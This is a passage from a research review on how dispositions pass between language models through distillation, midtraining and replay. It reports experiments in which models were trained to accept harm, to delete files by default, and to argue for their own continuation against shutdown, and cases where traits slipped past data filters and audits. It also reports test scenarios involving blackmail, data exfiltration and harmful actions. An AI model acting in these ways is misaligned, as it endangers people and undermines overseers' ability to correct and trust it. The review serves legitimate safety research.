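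A weak teacher can also share an origin with a strong student if the teacher comes from an earlier point in the same training run. Tang and colleagues tested this with saved checkpoints of Pythia-160M and found that less training made a model poor at picking up a preference before it made it poor at passing one on. When the training data was numbers from a teacher built on the 85,000-step checkpoint, later checkpoints picked up a stronger preference than that checkpoint did. When teachers supplied token probabilities instead, a teacher from step 2,000 passed its preference to much later students, but late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000.

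A developer who continues training an old model may therefore carry its traits forward through the old model's text, including traits nobody has noticed or tested for. A developer who switches to a new, larger base model has little reason to rely on this kind of transfer to instill values. Transfer between unrelated models is more plausible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, because ordinary prose can carry traces of a trait that any model can pick up.

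## Decision tendencies that cross from one model family to another

Training on lists of numbers transfers traits only weakly between models with different bases. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats wrote a million such lists. A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on them named cats in only a few percent of its answers, against 57–80% for students with the teacher's own base. Ordinary prose seems to transfer more. The post *subliminal learning across models* reports that normal-looking text passed a liking for Catholicism, New York City and even Stalin between model families. A developer who wants to install values would care more about how a model weighs harm against a goal, and Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether answers to science questions can transfer that.

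### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen trained harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They used 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the model either delays the change until the risk is gone or treats 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, they pushed the model's internal activations towards the unwanted ending while raising the probability of the wanted one, so the model had to learn the tendency despite that push.

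The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, a test that puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its goal and people's safety. Harm avoidance is the share of these choices in which the model protects people. In other scenarios, only property is at risk, and pragmatism is the share of those choices in which the model pursues its goal.

The harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B scored 56.3% on harm avoidance, the original model 50.6% and the harm-accepting version 24.9%. The gap between the two altered teachers was 31.4 points for Qwen3-32B and 26.8 points for Mistral. Knowledge, instruction following and compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly in any version, so the teachers in each pair differed mainly in harm avoidance.

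Tang and Yen also trained a control version of each teacher on neutral scenarios in the same format, such as whether to give a distance in metres or feet. Each control's harm avoidance stayed close to the original model's. This check mattered because in an earlier attempt with agree-or-disagree statements, neutral training alone had reproduced 59–68% of the shift.

All the versions then answered 16,364 science questions, writing out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all four versions of the teacher answered it correctly at least once, which left 6,943 questions for the Qwen teachers. Each student therefore trained on correct answers to the same questions, whichever version had written them. None of the questions asked for anything harmful, and a physics problem doesn't involve weighing injuries against profit. If a student could learn only what its training text shows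 openly, it should not have picked up the teacher's disposition.

### The gap between the students

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. All three are smaller and weaker than the teachers, and none shares a base model with either. But Qwen2.5-7B has the same developer as the Qwen teacher and splits text into tokens in the same way, and Ministral has the same developer as the Mistral teacher. IBM's Granite has no such tie to either teacher.

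The table gives harm avoidance in percent. The last column gives the difference between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, calculated before rounding. Tang and Yen call this difference the imprinting gap.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | After original teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
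| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

With the Qwen teachers, the gap between the Qwen2.5-7B students was 88% as large as the gap between the teachers, and the gap between the Granite students was 75% as large. Two more training runs with other seeds gave smaller gaps, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. Across all three runs, the gap averaged 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 points for Granite, or 74% and 62% of the teachers' gap. The harm-avoiding teacher's student scored significantly higher than the other teacher's student in every run.

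Even these percentages are approximate, because the students reasoned step by step before choosing, and Tang and Yen don't say which prompt produced the teachers' scores. That omission matters because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35% of cases when it reasoned first and in 17% when it answered directly.

The Mistral teachers passed on much less. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was about half the teachers' own, and Granite's was close to zero. Ministral's gap was only 6 points even though it shares a developer with its teacher, so a common developer is evidently not enough for strong transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

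A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading here. The original Mistral teacher avoids harm slightly more often than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B (36.8% against 35.3%), but training Qwen on the teacher's answers lowered its score to 26.6%.

In one test scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher argued that leading organisations already run this risk and chose the faster routes, but the student of the harm-avoiding teacher put the duty to minimise harm first and kept the slower ones.

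Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also became less willing to sacrifice property when nobody was in danger. This willingness, scored as pragmatism, fell from 94.7% to 81.7% in Granite and from 93.5% to 85.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher had lost some pragmatism too (87.0%, against 92.3% for the original model), so the students may have copied its whole trade-off, including the loss of pragmatism that a developer wouldn't want.

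### Refusals stayed out of it

Students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two sets of harmful requests. The teachers themselves barely differed on either test, so these results do not show that refusals resist this kind of transfer. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher fulfilled 30.7% of the requests and the harm-avoiding one 31.4%.

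Fine-tuning changed how often the models refused requests, but the direction depended on the student. Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 34% of the SORRY-Bench requests before training and 41–49% after training on text from any of the three Qwen teachers. Granite's fulfillment rate fell from 33% to 22–25%.

### Ability moved as well

The students also got better at answering exam questions. On science questions held out of training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.5% to between 54.8% and 57.9%, closing roughly half of the gap to its teachers, which scored about 74% on the whole test. Ministral gained 6 to 8 points. Granite, which started much closer to its teachers, gained 2 to 4 points. This gain was not statistically significant, but its gains of about 3 points in non-science subjects were.

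Training on the same answers transferred both the disposition and the capability, which counts against the simple view that only dispositions transfer between models. At most, the disposition transferred more completely, but the two fractions aren't strictly comparable, since one compares two students and the other compares a student with an earlier version of itself.

Some of the gain may be existing ability that training made easier to use. Scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B also reached 54–55% on the held-out questions when it trained on its own answers and a teacher only scored them. Those answers grew from 444 tokens to more than 600, so the model may have learned mainly to reason at greater length.

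### Two percent of the tokens

To locate the signal, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which in their study were tokens ranked first by the teacher that wrote the answer but not by the opposite teacher. They then retrained the students with those tokens left out of the loss, so the students still read them as context but didn't learn to produce them.

About 2% of positions were divergent, and none of them looks like a safety issue. The most frequent were words such as "the" and "with", punctuation and formatting marks. The harm-accepting teacher diverged on "spread", "how" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding teacher on "hold", "outcome" and "held". "How" was divergent in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other's. Because the divergent words are so ordinary, deleting suspicious words from the data would miss most of them.

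| Student | Gap with all tokens | Gap with random tokens masked | Gap with divergence tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens removed 64% of Granite's gap and 28% of Qwen2.5-7B's, compared with masking equally many random tokens. Accuracy on the held-out questions did not change significantly. Granite's result is firmer, because Qwen2.5-7B's masked gap of 19.6 points is larger than the 18.7 points in one of its unmasked runs, so chance could account for much of its drop. The remaining gap was statistically significant in both students, which means that other tokens also carry part of the signal, or that comparing only each teacher's top choice misses many places where the teachers differ.

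### Rewritten answers, and no teacher text at all

If the signal sits in word choice, having another model paraphrase the answers should weaken it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students paraphrase the answers of all three Qwen teachers, then trained every student on each paraphraser's versions. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained significantly more harm-avoidant than the harm-accepting teacher's.

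The paraphrases stayed close to the original wording. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote them, more than 90% of the words from divergent positions still appeared somewhere in the new text, and 63–66% were also at divergent positions there, compared with 6–12% of words from random positions. More extensive rewriting might have removed more.

The gap also depended on which model rewrote the text. Granite's gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, 14.7 when Ministral did, and 7.3 when Granite did its own. Ministral's gap was also much smaller after its own rewriting (3.7) than after Granite's (14.2). This hints that putting the answers in the student's own words removes some of the teacher's disposition along with its style, which would be a drawback for anyone who uses such rewriting to protect ability. Each figure comes from a single run. Rewriters also added shifts of their own. Ministral's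 paraphrases of the original teacher's answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 14.5 points, while Granite's raised it by 18.6.

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote their own answers to the 6,943 questions and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored them. Averaged over three seeds, the gap between students of opposite teachers was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. Nearly all of the Qwen2.5-7B gap came from the harm-accepting teacher's student, since the harm-avoiding teacher's student scored about the same as the original teacher's. Granite lost accuracy on the held-out questions in all nine runs. The smaller gaps don't prove that on-policy distillation transfers dispositions less well, because Tang and Yen used a learning rate ten times lower than for training on teacher-written answers and did not tune it.

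### Later safety training narrows the difference

Tang and Yen tested whether a student can be repaired after training on a harm-accepting teacher's answers, using students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen teachers.

Plain SFT on 5,000 safety answers backfired. Harm avoidance dropped to 3–8% in all four students, and accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 13 to 27 points. The students also fulfilled at least 60% of HarmBench requests, up from 7–21%.

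Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, worked better. With 5,000 pairs from a general safety dataset, harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student and from 28.1% to 65.5% in its Granite student. The original teacher's students also improved, to 52.1% and 72.5%, so a gap remained. It narrowed slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.6 to 12.8 points, and more for Granite, from 16.6 to 7.0. Training on pairs written in the style of ManagerBench itself did not close the gap either.

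After the general safety training, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher fulfilled 4% of HarmBench requests, while the original teacher's student fulfilled 7%. Someone who checked only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the harm-accepting teacher's student was safer.

Mixing the two teachers' answers in the training data was a simpler remedy. When the original teacher wrote half of the answers and the harm-accepting teacher wrote the other half, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from its level after training on the original teacher's answers alone. For Granite to match its own level, the original teacher had to write three quarters of the answers.

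Tang and Yen also tested for the disposition in tool-using agents that could turn to a forbidden tool when the permitted way kept failing. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, the harm-accepting teacher's students chose it more often. The rates were 30.6% against 25.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, counting only scenarios where it used any tool, and 74.7% against 68.1% for Granite. These results are shaky because training on the Qwen teachers' answers had made Qwen2.5-7B stop calling tools in most scenarios, and because the order of the Granite students depends on how one scores the scenarios they abandoned.

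### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a habit of action rather than a stated choice. They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was right, until it deleted by default. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that gave no reason to delete, such as producing a report. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean", and trained students on the rest. They tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where archiving would work as well as deleting.

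The table shows how often the student's first real action was destructive, in percent.

| Teacher | Student | Same base model? | Before | After, average of three seeds | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 1.2 | 35.5 | 8.8, 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.2, 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | No, but related | 3.6 | 16.6 | 0.0, 28.0 |
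| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | No, but related | 1.2 | 16.0 | 5.2, 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 16.2 | 25.5 | 3.6, 37.4 |

Meta made the 3B Llama by pruning the 8B one and training the result further, so the two models are related but not identical. Llama to Qwen is the only pair that crosses families, and its two models are close in size. One of that pair's three seeds ended well below the untrained Qwen.

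In the weak-to-strong case, with a 3B teacher and an 8B student, the rate rose from 1.2% to 16.0%. But an 8B student reached 16.4% when its teacher had been fine-tuned on random harmless tasks, and 6.9% when its teacher had learned the original 150 tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Training on such short plans apparently teaches a model to act at once instead of investigating first, and sometimes that action is a deletion. Neither the 3B-to-8B pair nor the Llama-to-Qwen pair had its own control, so the teacher's tendency may have contributed little to either result. In a smaller test with shell commands, the 3B teacher had no effect on the 8B student, whereas Qwen's use of the teacher's preferred command rose from 0% to 45% of 20 tasks.

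Transfer between copies of the 8B model is much more robust. Dang and colleagues let agents inspect files and accounts before acting, and ran their commands in a simulated system. The biased teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible-tool teacher and 6.4% for the untrained model.

The researchers could not identify what carried the habit. A language model that audited the filtered plans found one bad example in 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the transfer. The visible actions in the remaining plans were milder than those in the control teacher's plans, so a student imitating them should have become more careful. The filter may have contributed, because it discarded 39–84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. The set of remaining prompts might contain information about the teacher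 even when every remaining plan is harmless. Yet with larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still transferred.

Habits that depend on a trigger seem to transfer poorly. When the teacher had learned to delete only after a particular phrase, its students inherited none of that habit, though the habit was also weaker in this teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that students picked up benchmark performance from the teacher's written text, even from lists of numbers. The teacher had also learned to refuse almost every time a trigger appeared, but that habit mostly did not transfer.

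### Models that take their teacher's name

Fine-tuning on a teacher's prose can also change which model the student says it is. The base model OLMo-3-32B, fine-tuned on 1,000 everyday questions with human-written answers, called itself Claude in 2.8% of its replies to questions about its identity. When it was fine-tuned instead on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the same questions, with every mention of a model or AI company removed, it did so in 52.8% of replies. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies in which it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%. Both teachers were stronger than OLMo and unrelated to it.

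The probable explanation involves no hidden code. OLMo's pretraining text contains millions of mentions of ChatGPT and many samples of chatbot writing, so the model has seen which style goes with which name. Once it writes like Claude, it completes the picture. Several observations fit this account:

- Older base models, which saw less AI-written text in pretraining, showed smaller effects.
- Trained models usually gave the name of an older and more famous member of the teacher's family, not the teacher's own.
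- Rewriting the Claude answers in broken "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its 66 points, so the content mattered there too.

The effect was larger in OLMo-3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B than in smaller models from the same families. If that pattern continues, stronger students may be more prone to this transfer because they have learned more about which manner belongs to which character. Fine-tuned assistants were much less predictable than base models. Each result comes from one training run and 22 questions.

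After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, an older and probably weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B often adopted Claude's name but not its position on Taiwan. It called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its replies on the subject, while Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested in all of its own. A model easily picks up an identity it already associates with a style, but changing a position its developers trained into it apparently takes more than 1,000 unrelated answers.

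Something similar may be happening outside the laboratory. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that three AI detectors attributed text from two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, almost entirely to Claude. Reports have linked both models to campaigns to train on Claude's output.

### Self-checking that stayed on the surface

Unlike these successful attempts, Sadasivan's April 2026 attempt to teach small models habits such as checking their work and admitting uncertainty failed. Three large models took turns writing each training answer. Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth, GLM-5 rigour and MiniMax M2.7 self-criticism, and GLM-5 then merged the results. The students came from three model families and had between 0.6 and 2.3 billion parameters, so the teachers were much stronger than the students.

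The 0.6B student learned phrases of self-correction but not the skill. When Sadasivan scored the versions from before and after training with the same judge instructions, the score for awareness of its own uncertainty fell slightly, from 12.39 to 12.07 out of 25. An early evaluation had shown a gain of 33.9 points because the judge counted hedging phrases as evidence of good judgement.

Larger students lost more ability. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a coding test fell from 83.5% to 67.7%, partly because 89% of the teachers' answers were essays and the student began to write essays about code. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, was trained on answers about French cooking that contained the right facts, but the share of required facts in its own answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%. Sadasivan attributes this drop to the uniform style of the training answers, which training reinforced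 at the expense of the facts.

The conflict with Tang and Yen may have more to do with the kind of disposition than with size, though their students were at least three times larger. The student already has the skill to choose safety over speed when given both options. But checking an answer is only useful to a model that can find its own mistakes, and a 0.6B model often can't. A disposition that depends on a skill can transfer only as far as the student has that skill. This would favour a strong student learning from a weak teacher, but nobody has run Sadasivan's experiment in that direction.

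### A small model's reasoning in a large model's prompt

Most of the fine-tuning evidence on these tendencies comes from weaker students trained on stronger teachers' text. The clearest example of a habit passing from a weaker model to a stronger one involves no fine-tuning of the stronger model. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to repair programs without changing correct lines. Edit precision, the share of changed lines that the repair needed, rose from 43.9% to 67.7%. They then gave the 9B model's written reasoning about each bug to five stronger models, which wrote the repair.

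Precision rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points in all of the models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are unrelated to the 9B model. Their success rates at fixing the bugs changed by −1.5 to +4.3 points. Qwen3.8-Max's precision rose from 56.2% to 68.6%, slightly above the 9B model's 67.9%, while its success rate fell from 83.0% to 82.3%, still far above the 9B model's 64.6%. Its transfer fractions are therefore 1.06 for precision and 0.04 for success rate, close to the 1 and 0 that would be ideal for installing values. Most models' edits also became shorter, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed an average of 5.2 lines with its own reasoning and 6.0 with the 9B model's.

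The effect depended on the 9B model's training. When Qwen3.6-27B was given the untrained 9B model's reasoning instead, its precision rose by only 2.6 points and its success rate fell by 7.4 points.

However, the 9B model's reasoning partly gave the stronger models the answer. In 71% of tasks, it quoted every faulty line, and a model that is told where the fault is has less reason to rewrite the rest. Zhan and colleagues supplied new reasoning for each bug and did not test whether a stronger model still edits more carefully on the next bug when it is given no reasoning.

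## Installing values with another model's text and the cost in ability

Stronger models picked up the 9B model's careful editing only while its reasoning was in their prompts. To make a habit last, a developer has to train it into the student, but training on another model's text can teach the student a style in which it reasons badly. De la Fuente and Conmy studied this using only teachers that were stronger than their students. They measured the gain in a trait and the loss of ability in the same students, then tested whether the trait survived further training.

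### Stronger traits, lower scores

Their main test of ability was GPQA Diamond, the hard subset of GPQA. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps of reasoning. With so few questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

The student, Qwen3.5-4B, learned one of two traits. To teach concern for animal welfare, GPT-4.1 answered 500 everyday questions, such as whether to kill a harmless spider, following a short statement that suffering matters whatever the species. To teach self-preservation, GPT-4.1 answered questions about AI systems as though its own continued operation were worth protecting. GPT-4.1 or the student then rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit.

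A judge model scored concern for animals from 0 to 5 on 200 new prompts. Another model held 36 conversations with each student about shutdown or replacement and scored the student's self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one conversation, a student playing a university help-desk assistant kept arguing that the university should leave it running during an account migration, and it scored 8.

Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger trait in both cases than training on the student's own rewrites, but it lowered GPQA scores by roughly ten more points. The results were in the same direction when the student had also written the first version of the answers.

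The extra loss of ability seemed to depend on how unfamiliar the text was rather than on teacher strength, since it appeared with Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites but not with Qwen3.6-27B's. But the more familiar text sometimes taught the trait less well. Students trained on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites scored 1.65 for animal welfare, against 2.03 with GPT-4.1's. For self-preservation they scored 7.6, about the same as the 7.7 from the student's own rewrites. One plausible reason is that SFT changes a student most where the student gave the text low probability. Rewriting an opinion in the student's own words removes unfamiliar phrasing, but it may also tone down the opinion. If so, an unfamiliar weak teacher would present the same trade-off, and a smaller model from the student's own family might reduce ability less. No comparable experiment has tested either case.

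### Model Spec Midtraining

The trade-off also appears in Model Spec Midtraining, a method for installing values that Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in May 2026. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave and why. The model first continues its pretraining on synthetic documents, such as articles and reports, that discuss the spec. This stage is called midtraining. The model then learns from example answers that follow the spec. The documents are meant to influence which principle the model takes from the examples.

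One of their experiments used a liking for cream cheese. Some documents connected it with affordability and others with America, and the later examples showed only the liking itself. If the method works, the same examples should make one model favour affordable things and the other favour America. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this with six open models. They wanted to know whether documents and examples together did more than the sum of their separate effects. If *T* is the strength of the broader preference, the test is whether

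$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}) > 0$$

The difference was clearly positive in six of twelve cases and marginally so in a seventh. For Mistral-Nemo, it was 0.199 for affordability and 0.010 for America. For Llama, it was −0.040 for affordability and 0.160 for America. The documents produced much of the effect whether or not the examples followed.

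De la Fuente and Conmy used a more serious version. The student was Qwen3-32B, and the spec was a philosophy of impermanence intended to make a model less self-interested. Claude Opus, a stronger, unrelated model, wrote 9,963 answers with reasoning that applied this philosophy. The test put the student in fictional scenarios where it could cause someone's death or secretly send data out. The rate of harmful actions is the average over the two kinds of scenario.

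Training on the Claude answers nearly eliminated the harmful actions, but it also lowered Qwen3-32B's GPQA score by about 22 points, a drop that Li, Wichers and colleagues had not reported. When Qwen3-32B was trained on philosophical answers it had written itself, it kept more of its accuracy but took harmful actions more often than after training on Claude's.

### Replay

Replay means mixing the student's own answers to generic prompts into the training data. De la Fuente and Conmy used it as follows:

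1. Before any training, Qwen3-32B answered 2,956 generic instructions that had nothing to do with impermanence, writing out its reasoning.
2. They shuffled these answers together with the 9,963 Claude answers, so that replay made up about 23% of the examples.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the whole mixture in a single pass.

The table compares this with the alternatives, in percent. The rows come from several test sessions, so small differences between them mean little.

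| Value examples | Generic answers | GPQA | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70 | 40–46 |
| By Claude Opus | None | 48 | 2–3 |
| By Qwen3-32B | None | 61 | 12 |
| By Claude Opus | By Qwen3-32B, mixed in from the start | 69 | 4 |
| By Claude Opus | By Qwen3-32B, added afterwards | 71 | 41 |
| By Claude Opus | By Claude Sonnet, mixed in from the start | 39 | 1 |

Mixing in replay from the start recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy and kept about 95% of the reduction in harmful actions. In each of three training runs, it did better on both measures than having Qwen write the value examples. A single run that trained all the parameters gave a similar result: accuracy was 65% instead of 51%, and harmful actions were at 5% instead of 1%.

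Timing matters because of what each part of the data rewards. On text that the original student wrote, the SFT loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the original student's predictions, *p*₀, and the current student's, *p*_θ. Training on the mixture therefore minimises roughly

$$L_{\text{value}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where λ reflects the amount of replay and the divergence is measured on generic prompts. The second term is zero at the start and exerts no overall pull. It grows only when the value examples begin to change how the student answers generic prompts, for example by changing its style of reasoning. A student can keep both terms low by applying the philosophy where it is relevant and reasoning in its own way elsewhere.

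When replay comes afterwards, the first term is gone. The original student, with its original values, has the lowest possible loss on what remains, and nothing in the data holds the new values in place. A student could in principle recover its reasoning and keep the values, but in the experiment its rate of harmful actions returned to the original level. (That run was not a continuation of the mixed-replay runs, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.)

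Sonnet's generic answers failed for a related reason. They replaced *p*₀ with another unfamiliar writer, so the second term no longer drew the student back to its own style. The student gave a final answer to only 52.5% of GPQA questions, compared with 99.0% when Qwen had answered the same generic prompts. This was one run with one outside writer, but it shows that generic examples alone are not enough. A weak teacher's generic answers would probably fail too if its style differed as much from the student's.

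Combining replay with another remedy didn't help. Leaving out the 5% of Claude's tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability had, alone, raised accuracy to 63% and left harmful actions at 4%. With both remedies, accuracy was 66% but harmful actions rose to 14%. Some of the omitted tokens presumably helped instill the values.

Work on forgetting supports using the student's own text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a 2-million-parameter model on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Replaying the model's own outputs prevented all forgetting of the earlier tasks. In more realistic tests with language models, self-generated samples could replace real pretraining data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay in a full post-training mixture, which includes answers and reasoning from the unmodified Nemotron 3 Super, the model its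 developers were adapting.

The quality of the replayed answers also matters. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer prompts from its earlier tasks and replayed only the answers that scored well. They attribute the benefit mainly to the model writing the answers itself, but replaying its own low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay of stored examples.

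The evidence for replay in value training comes mostly from GPQA. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether the student's reasoning stayed intact on prompts about impermanence, where nothing competed with the Claude style.

### Wash-out under later training

Developers rarely stop training after they have installed a value. Wash-out is the loss of a trained behaviour during later, unrelated training. De la Fuente and Conmy tested it on two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released. One had learned only from the Claude-written answers, and the other had gone through midtraining on documents first. Both then trained further on harmless generic answers that the student had written. The share of the installed effect lost is

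$$\frac{\text{harmful actions after further training} - \text{harmful actions before it}}{\text{original model's harmful actions} - \text{harmful actions before it}}$$

At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the effect, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one training run. GPQA accuracy recovered as the values faded, so a developer who tracked only ability would have seen an improvement.

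Prasanna and colleagues restored mathematical ability in damaged students with a small amount of each student's own text, but the same treatment can undo much of the value training in a student that has just learned new values.

Midtraining also seemed to help before any wash-out. In a separate session, the midtrained version scored 56.6% on GPQA, compared with 46.0% for the version without midtraining, and took harmful actions in 4.3% of cases instead of 12.3%. The drop in harmful actions came entirely from the data scenarios, where the rate fell from 20% to zero. In the scenarios involving a death, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

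Data that contradicts a value tests it more severely than harmless data does. Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. Several newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini, wrote the documents. The model then learned from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. In new cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the cheaper crew against the charter, that figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often.

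They found a smaller but still large effect when they repeated Li, Wichers and colleagues' own experiment with Qwen2.5-32B. With midtraining, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples opposed the spec, and to 67%, the original model's rate, when 20% did. Without midtraining, 2% brought the rate to 65%. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples opposed the spec. Most of these results come from one run each.

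If a weak teacher acts against its own values in one answer out of fifty, those answers may undo much of what the others teach. The opposing examples in these experiments were deliberate and consistent, however, so a weak teacher's scattered lapses might do less harm.

Studies disagree about whether the effects of midtraining survive later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the versions still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or agent tasks. The dataset came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that documents changed a base model's misalignment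 more when they were introduced later in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with Claude models. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. These documents described a whole character, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios. OpenAI also left out all safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but no study has varied them separately.

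Document training also reduces ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) found that the standard method severely damaged models' reasoning early in training, even when the documents had nothing to do with the intended behaviour. The remedy is similar to replay. After every other training step, the model writes some text, the original model scores it, and the loss penalises the difference between their predictions. This penalty prevented the damage despite making up less than 1% of the total loss.

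### Safety answers that the student writes itself

If another model's style causes much of the harm, the simplest way to avoid it is to have the student write all the training answers. But a student that often complies with harmful requests won't produce many refusals unless told to. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told the student that a prompt was harmful and instructed it to refuse. They kept the answers that a separate safety model accepted, then trained the student on them without the instruction. They also trained it on its normal answers to harmless prompts, which served much the same purpose as replay.

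Their mathematics shows why the student is the closest source of acceptable text. Let *p* be the student's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that its answer passes the safety filter, and *p*⁺ its distribution over passing answers only. For any other writer whose passing answers follow a distribution *r*,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

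If one in five of the student's answers passes, the first term is about 1.6, and no writer can make it smaller. The second term is zero only if the writer's passing answers have exactly the same distribution as the student's. Telling the student to refuse changes this distribution somewhat, so the method's divergence is close to the minimum only if that change is small. A smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its ability.

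The table compares this method with SafeChain, which uses the same prompts but takes its answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with 685 billion parameters. The students are Qwen3 models. HarmBench measures harmful answers, and the reasoning score is the average of four tests in mathematics and science. All figures are percentages.

| Student | Harmful: before | Teacher-written | Student-written | Reasoning: before | Teacher-written | Student-written |
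|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4 | 58.6 | 40.4 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 52.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| 4B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 9.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 8B | 35.1 | 41.2 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 |

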